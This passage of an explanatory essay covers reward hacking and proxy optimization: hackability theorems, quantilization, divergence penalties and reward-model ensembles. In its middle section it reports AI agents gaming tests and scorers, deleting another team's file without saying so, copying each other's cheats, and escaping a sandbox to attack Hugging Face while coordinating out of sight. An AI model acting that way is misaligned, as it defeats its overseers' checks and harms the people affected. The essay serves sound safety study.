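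where U and V are averages over whatever happens under each policy. Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the goal. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The goal V is the number of clean rooms, and the proxy U counts only some of them. If U counts only the attic, it is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises U from 0 to 1 and lowers V from 2 to 1. If U counts the attic and bedroom, it is unhackable, because any increase in U at least makes up for losing the kitchen, the only room U leaves out.

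This changes once the robot's policy can involve chance. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40 per cent of the time. If it stops cleaning the kitchen and cleans the attic 50 per cent of the time, U rises from 0.4 to 0.5 while V falls from 1.4 to 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every environment their model covers, a proxy is unhackable over the set of all policies, including those that involve chance, only if it ranks every policy exactly as the goal does, or if either the proxy or the goal gives every policy the same value.

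The result holds because each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of policies, as in the work of Karwowski and colleagues. If the proxy and the goal point in even slightly different directions, some small change in policy raises the score on one and lowers it on the other. Such a change is possible even among policies that score almost as high as possible on the proxy. But if the robot has only a finite list of policies, as it does when it must either clean a room or not, there is always some proxy that is unhackable, nontrivial and different from the goal.

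But a hackable proxy can still pass the maximum test. Suppose the proxy gives 3 points for a clean attic and 1 for each of the other rooms. It is hackable because cleaning only the attic scores 3 points, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 2. Yet its highest-scoring outcome is three clean rooms, which is what the owner wants. Almost every proxy is hackable under the theorem because a harmful exchange between any two policies counts, even one that no optimizer would make on its way to the maximum.

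Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition counts a policy with a low proxy score and a very high goal value as a problem, even if training is unlikely to find that policy. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a solution to climate change. They suggest that later work could ignore small losses in V, or weight each pair of policies by how likely training is to encounter it.

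In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth looks for conditions under which maximizing a proxy does harm. He starts from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about incomplete proxies, which he finds too weak because it guarantees harm only if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. He also finds it too strong, because its compactness condition excludes any goal with a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly fail in such cases too.

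In Neth's example, people value happiness, x, and beauty, y. The goal is x + y, neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ be at most 20. The best possible world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A proxy that measures only happiness reaches its maximum when x is about 4.25 and y is zero, for a total of 4.25. Whether this counts as harm depends on the starting point:

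| Starting world | Total at the start | Total at the proxy's maximum | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of each | 4 | 4.25 | +0.25 |
| 3 of each | 6 | 4.25 | −1.75 |

Neth proposes one condition for each way of falling short. *Minimal balance* requires that in every best possible world, at least one attribute the proxy omits is above its floor. Maximizing the proxy pushes all the omitted attributes to their floors, so under this condition it cannot reach a best possible world. Minimal balance holds in both rows of the table. *Actual balance* requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor now, and that every feasible world with this attribute at its floor would be worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy is then worse than doing nothing. This condition holds only in the second row.

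Actual balance is the more useful condition for the maximum test because it concerns harm rather than imperfection. It is also easier to apply. People don't need to put numbers on the goal. They only need to judge whether the present world is better than any feasible one in which the omitted attribute is at its minimum, which they can do for many attributes.

Neth's argument, like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, is about where optimization ends up if it continues to the proxy's maximum. It doesn't show how quickly optimization would get there or when the harm would begin. Neth accepts this limit, but thinks it foolish to hope that we'll all be dead before the proxy fails. Marklund and colleagues' theorem has a similar limit, since it predicts catastrophe only for a very capable AI.

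### Comparing proxies by what they survive

A better use of the test is to compare proxies by how far each can be optimized before results on the goal get worse. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n illustrates this. Suppose proxy A has α = 1 and β = 0.2, as in the earlier example, and proxy B has α = 0.8 and β = 0.1. Optimizing B improves results on the goal less at first than optimizing A does, but the gains shrink more slowly.

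| n | K | Gain in goal with A | Gain in goal with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 1.38 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 | 1.53 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 0 | 1.50 |

According to the formula, the goal eventually falls without limit under both proxies, so a test based only on unlimited optimization would reject both. A developer who plans to draw ten replies should choose A, and one who plans to draw thousands should choose B. The comparison is fair only if the developer uses the same search method for both proxies.

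Engineers treat bridges this way, and the approach has the weakness that Yudkowsky identified. The developer has to know how hard anyone will ever optimize the proxy. Someone may choose A for a product that samples ten replies, and a colleague may later use A to train a stronger model.

An unreached maximum should count against a proxy, but how much depends on how firmly something limits the optimization. If two proxies perform equally well up to n = 60,000, and someone can describe a disastrous outcome that only one of them would score highly, the other is the better choice. That outcome is a minor concern if the proxy will only ever rank ten replies from a fixed model, but a serious one if developers will keep training more capable systems on the proxy or if a single failure would be irreversible.

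### How far present systems push

Reports of AI models cheating on tasks led people to ask Turner whether he had been wrong about reward. He answered in a later essay that "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended solution that earns a high reward, for example by writing the expected test answers directly into its code. In reward optimization, a system pursues the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the function that calculates it. Turner thinks nearly all known cases are specification gaming. When Anthropic ran an experiment to lead Claude step by step towards altering its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

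Turner has nevertheless become less confident since 2022. Language models are trained on a lot of text about AI systems that seek reward, and may come to behave that way. They also have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen any tendency to seek it. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that reliably tampers with its reward when it could complete the task instead. He warns that a model's written reasoning can't settle the question, because "to get a higher reward, I should do this" may just be a loose way of talking about doing well.

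The distinction is important for predicting a system's goals, but specification gaming alone is enough to make a proxy unreliable. If the proxy is the share of tests that a program passes, its maximum is 100 per cent. Present systems reach it every day, so the question of an unreachable maximum doesn't arise for proxies like this. A program that solves the problem and one that merely contains the expected answers both get the maximum score.

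The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rates, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

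The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. One agent had to free space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

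These results show that present systems can reach the point where a proxy and a goal diverge, on everyday work. They don't show how far any system pushes towards a proxy's maximum. Deleting a colleague's file is a careless shortcut, far less extreme than flooding a building. Greater capability doesn't seem to always lead to more cheating, since Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs and the earlier Claude Opus 5 in 14.1 per cent. These rates are quite uncertain (1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5), but differences in training probably explain more of the range between models than differences in how hard they search.

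*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the bolder inference that such cheating is a sign of worse trouble where the stakes are higher. This may be true, but higher stakes don't imply stronger optimization. A best-of-10,000 search for spelling answers optimizes the proxy far more strongly than a single run of a medical task, even though the medical task has higher stakes.

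A low rate of cheating in single runs can become a high one under selection. Suppose an agent cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs on each of 25 tasks, and a developer runs each task 100 times and keeps the run with the highest score. If cheating runs score higher than honest ones, the developer can expect to keep a cheating run on 55 per cent of tasks. But the agent would have the same average rate if it cheated in 20 per cent of runs on one task and never on the other 24. The developer would then almost always keep a cheating run on that task and never on the others, for an overall rate of about 4 per cent. Because the average is the same in both cases, the developer needs the rate for each task.

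Measured rates of cheating may also be too low. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating if it leaves the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules forbid. The institute uses a language model to look for cheating in records of each run, and treats its counts as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases.

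The rate of cheating also depends on the agent's surroundings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents who rarely cheated alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94 per cent cheated if the teammate's work had been accepted. Seeing an accepted cheat also raised the rate on a new problem from 32 to 70 per cent. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. A group of agents can therefore push a proxy much further than tests of single agents would suggest, because once one agent discovers a high-scoring trick, others can copy it.

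Something similar happened outside a planned experiment in July 2026. Faisal reports that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. This doesn't establish that they valued the score for its own sake, but it is much closer to searching for an evaluator's errors than copying expected answers into code is. If each agent working alone had one chance in a thousand of finding a particular flaw in the scorer, there would be about a 70 per cent chance that at least one of the 1,200 would find it, and that agent could use the bulletin board to tell the rest.

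## What to do when a proxy fails the test

If V keeps rising with U, the proxy has passed, and the developer only needs to expect V to be lower than the scores indicate. If V falls from the first step of optimization, the developer needs a different proxy, because limiting the optimization can only slow the loss. The responses below are mainly for proxies that help at moderate scores and fail at higher ones.

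### Repair the proxy and test it again

Repairing a proxy makes sense when someone can look at its bad maximum and name what is missing. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, a policy sets lockdown rules during a pandemic, and the proxy omits the political damage some decisions cause. The obvious repair is to add a term for that damage. Its weight doesn't have to be exact, since even a tenth of the proper weight for friends prevented unlimited loss in the student's app.

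Each repair moves the maximum, as the patches to the cauldron task did, so the developer has to test again. Yudkowsky calls the end point of this process a "full coverage" agent, whose objective includes everything people care about. Nobody knows how to write such an objective, so repair works best for narrow tasks.

A reward model is harder to repair because nobody wrote down what it rewards. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to data that record which of two replies people prefer but not by how much. If everyone prefers reply A to reply B, a model that scores A 5 points higher and one that scores it 50 points higher both fit the data almost perfectly. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest also recording how strong each preference is.

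A developer can also retest a proxy quickly without training anything. Suppose the developer plans to subtract λ points from the score for each unit of K. The best possible policy under this penalty multiplies the probability of each ordinary reply by a factor proportional to e^(U/λ). The developer can therefore estimate that policy's average V by drawing ordinary replies and taking the average of V weighted by e^(U/λ).

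For example, let four equally likely replies have proxy scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and goal values V of 1, 5, 6 and 2. The average V is 3.5 before training. The predicted average after training is 3.55 if the penalty strength λ is 3, 3.18 if it is 1 and 2.51 if it is 0.5, so this proxy is safe only under a strong penalty. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried the method with one reward model as both proxy and goal, fewer than a thousand replies per prompt usually gave a stable estimate, though weaker penalties needed more. The method can reject a bad repair with little computation, but it will miss any flaw that none of the sampled replies exploits.

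### Choose at random from the best ordinary actions

Sometimes V rises at moderately high scores, but the maximum looks disastrous and nobody can say what to add. The developer then needs a way to get good scores without seeking the best one. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilization for this purpose in *Quantilizers* (2016), a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced. A quantilizer takes three steps:

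1. Start from a trusted distribution of actions, such as actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them.
2. Rank the actions by U.
3. Pick one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities.

With q = 1 this is imitation, and as q approaches zero it becomes maximization. Each action becomes at most 1/q times as likely as before, so expected harm of any kind can grow by at most a factor of 1/q. If 1 in 100,000 ordinary actions does serious harm, then with q = 0.01 the risk is at most 1 in 1,000, and it is that high only if every harmful action ranks in the top 1 per cent. A maximizer would do harm every time if a harmful action ranked highest. Taylor proved that no other method achieves a higher expected U under the same limit on harm.

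A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends best-of-n as a simpler method that is almost as good as a quantilizer. Best-of-100 makes no action more than 100 times as likely, so it has the same limit on harm as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. If scores are normally distributed, its average score is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.7 for the quantilizer.

*When to use quantilization* explains how to choose q. Reducing q raises the average score but also the limit on hidden harm. In the next table, U is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the hidden harm of an ordinary action averages 0.01 on the same scale.

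| q | Average U | Largest possible average harm | Guaranteed average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 0.02 | 2.42 | 0.50 | 1.92 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The guarantee for V assumes that whatever the proxy leaves out can only make things worse. If the omitted effects can be hugely good or hugely bad, ordinary actions may be acceptable only because the two balance out. A quantilizer could keep the bad effects and lose the good ones. *When to use quantilization* concludes that only imitation has any guarantee in this case.

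Actions drawn from the trusted distribution must also rarely do serious harm. If 1 in 100 did, a limit of 100 times that rate would allow every action to do serious harm.

Repeated decisions can also break the guarantee. Suppose a quantilizer decides each minute whether to buy or sell one share, and its trusted distribution does each half the time. With q = 0.5, it always takes the higher-scoring action. Suppose also that another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million of them, runs the result as code. Trades drawn from the trusted distribution would practically never spell out a particular malicious program, but the quantilizer could do so with certainty. Treating the whole series as a single decision restores the guarantee but reduces the gain from each trade. If the harms of separate decisions simply add up, the limit of 1/q still applies to the total.

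Sampling is practical when q is not too small. For example, a developer can draw 10,000 actions and pick at random from the top 100. But a reply to a reader's question in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought still describes training a system to quantilize by itself as an open problem.

### Penalize distance from trusted behaviour

In many experiments, V falls as training moves a policy away from the behaviour for which people checked the proxy. Developers usually respond by penalizing K, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments this had little more effect than stopping training early. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show why a weak penalty is dangerous. Training on the proxy instead of the goal multiplies a reply's relative weight by e^(X/λ), where X is the proxy's error on that reply. If the proxy overrates a reply by 3 points, the factor is about 20 when λ is 1 and about 400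 when λ is 0.5.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalizing the chi-squared divergence, χ², instead of K. Both use the ratio of an output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy. K averages the logarithm of this ratio over the new policy's outputs, while χ² averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. An output that has become 1,000 times as likely contributes 6.9 to the average for K and 999 to the average for χ². The policy that exploited a heavy tail with a K of only 0.013 would have a χ² of about 900.

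They also prove a guarantee for χ². Let r be the correlation between U and V under the base policy, and let ΔU and ΔV be the changes from the base policy's averages, each in standard deviations. Then

ΔV ≥ (1/r) × (ΔU − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

The gain in the proxy has to exceed a penalty that grows with distance and shrinks as the correlation improves. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter version:

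ΔV ≥ rΔU − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − ΔU²).

For best-of-n, χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1 if no two replies tie. With normally distributed proxy scores and a correlation of 0.8, the guarantees are:

| n | K | χ² | ΔU | Least ΔV (Laidlaw and colleagues) | Least ΔV (Liu, Sun and Zheng) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.03 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 1.54 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 9.3 | 1.87 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
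| 100 | 3.6 | 49.3 | 2.51 | −2.13 | −1.93 |

Both guarantees fall to zero just past n = 20, because the two formulas always reach zero at the same point. The tighter version guarantees a larger gain but doesn't extend the safe range. Both are lower bounds, not forecasts. If U and V were jointly normal, V would rise by 2.0 at n = 100, but a correlation measured on ordinary replies isn't enough to rule out a much worse result.

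For a chatbot that answers once, comparing the replies of the optimized and base policies is enough. A policy that acts repeatedly can take nearly the same actions as the base policy and still reach very different situations. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated insulin pump whose proxy counts the cost of insulin. The optimized policy gives only slightly less insulin each time, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The researchers therefore penalize distance between the situations the two policies reach, as well as between their actions. They estimate this distance by training a second network to tell the two policies' records apart.

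In the insulin simulation, the base policy scored −72.6 on the goal (in thousands), and training without a penalty scored −599. Penalizing actions alone gave −73.4 with K and −74.8 with χ², no better than the base policy. Including situations in the penalty gave −48.9 with K and −47.6 with χ², close to the −43.4 from training on the goal itself. Including situations clearly mattered more here than replacing K with χ². For a chatbot, χ² scored 16.94 and K scored 16.81, but this difference is smaller than the 0.27 by which the K results varied between runs. In the pandemic simulation, the best penalty achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement.

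These figures are somewhat flattering, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by looking at the goal. Liu, Sun and Zheng point out that this is impossible when the goal is unknown. They instead train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst goal that has a correlation of r with the proxy. They try several values of r and keep the policy with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin, but they acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose r.

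They compared their method with Laidlaw and colleagues' in five environments. It had better worst-case results and was competitive on the actual goal. The worst-case advantage is partly to be expected, because their method optimizes worst-case results. They also ran a fairer test in the traffic and pandemic simulations, using 1,000 random goals at each of several correlations. Their policies had higher average results over most of the range of correlations, and the results varied less.

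A second version of the method assumes that the goal is a weighted sum of known features. A developer can use the worst-case weights to see which features the policy is likely to sacrifice, which may help repair the proxy. But this version performed worse when the goal included features that the proxy omitted, while the general version's performance hardly changed. Proxies often fail the test because they omit a feature, so the general version is safer unless the list of features is complete.

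A correlation gives no information about situations that the base policy never visits. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that policies trained with the original method still entered some of these situations, because the network that estimated distance had too little training. Training that network further greatly reduced these visits. They left runs that entered unfamiliar situations out of their worst-case scores and reported the share of such situations separately, so a developer should read the two figures together.

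### Combine several reward models

If several reward models trained in the same way disagree about the highest-scoring outputs, some of those scores are probably errors peculiar to one model, which combining the models can remove. In 2023, Coste and colleagues combined five models in several ways. Taking the lowest score prevented overoptimization under best-of-n, and so did subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average score. The plain average did not prevent it when labels were noisy, because one model's large overestimate can raise the average. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods also needed a small penalty on K, but a single model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the gold score.

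Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion with data from human raters. They built some ensembles from reward models that shared their pretraining (the initial training on general text) and others from reward models pretrained separately. They then used best-of-n to choose summaries. A larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to an ordinary one 85.3 per cent of the time when a single reward model made the choice, 87.3 per cent when an ensemble with shared pretraining did, and 90 per cent when an ensemble with separate pretraining did.

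Even the more varied ensembles had errors in common. About 8 per cent of the assistant answers in the preference data were lists, compared with roughly half after reinforcement learning. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Every member of the ensemble gave these changes higher scores, so there was no disagreement to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that models often disagree about borderline cases but can all make the same mistake about outputs far from their training data. The maximum test looks for outputs of the second kind.

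Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since proved a result that fits both studies. If the models' errors average out to zero for every reply, training on the average of m models approaches the result of training on the goal, and the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m. If the models share a bias, training approaches the result of optimizing the biased score instead. Suppose each model's error has an independent part with a variance of 1 and a shared part with a variance of 0.25. Averaging five models reduces the total variance from 1.25 to 0.45, but averaging a hundred only reduces it to 0.26.

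The theorem is weak support for small ensembles. Its limit on the gap contains a constant that can be as large as e^(2M/λ)/λ, where M is the largest possible score. With M = 5 and λ = 1, that is about 22,000, so the theorem may guarantee almost nothing for five models. In Liu, Sun and Zheng's recent chatbot experiment, an ensemble improved only slightly on the base policy and had a lower worst-case result than their own method. Using models from different companies may not help much either, since Zhou's three families of judges shared many errors.

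### Settle for a satisfactory score

A developer may cap U at the point where V levels off, since any further score is worth nothing, but Yudkowsky explains why a cap isn't enough. Suppose U is 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Like the AI that had to make 15 widgets, an AI that maximizes expected U will still try to make success more certain. If an ordinary plan works 99.9 per cent of the time, building more agents to keep refilling the cauldron might raise this to 99.99 per cent. The gain in expected U is only 0.0009, but nothing else affects U, so the AI has reason to put any amount of effort into achieving it.

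The designer could instead tell the AI to accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. The AI would no longer need an extreme plan, but it could still choose one, because flooding the room also scores above 0.999. The result depends on how the AI chooses among acceptable plans. If part of its search favors plans that take up little disk space, and flooding the room is the shortest acceptable plan, the AI will flood the room. It might also build a second AI that maximizes U, since that would meet the threshold too. MIRI notes that a quantilizer can avoid this last problem if its trusted distribution gives a very low probability to handing the task to a maximizer.

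A threshold can work better when those who have to meet it also care about the goal. One reader of *When to use quantilization* imagined paying teachers for getting their pupils' test scores past a certain mark, rather than for every extra point. Good teachers would expect to reach the mark anyway, so they could stop teaching to the test, but bad teachers would still do it. The reply was that nothing in this argument limits how far teachers might go in exploiting the test.

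A developer can make a threshold safer by controlling how the system finds its plans. Suppose a language model keeps writing ordinary replies until one reaches a satisfactory score. If one in 50 ordinary replies reaches that score, the procedure is a quantilizer with q = 0.02, and any harm is at most 50 times as likely as in an ordinary reply.

### Matching the response to the result

| Response | Result that calls for it | Assumption it needs |
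|---|---|---|
| Repair the proxy | The maximum is bad for a reason that someone can name | Someone can measure what is missing, and the next maximum is acceptable |
| Quantilize | V rises at moderate scores, but the maximum may be disastrous | Ordinary actions seldom do harm, hidden effects are not large benefits, and separate decisions don't combine to do harm |
| Penalize distance | V falls as the policy moves away from trusted behaviour | The correlation under the base policy is known, and the new policy stays within situations that the base policy visits |
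| Combine reward models | Models disagree about the highest-scoring outputs | Their errors are mostly independent |
| Settle for a satisfactory score | V levels off while U keeps rising | The system has a safe way of choosing among satisfactory plans |
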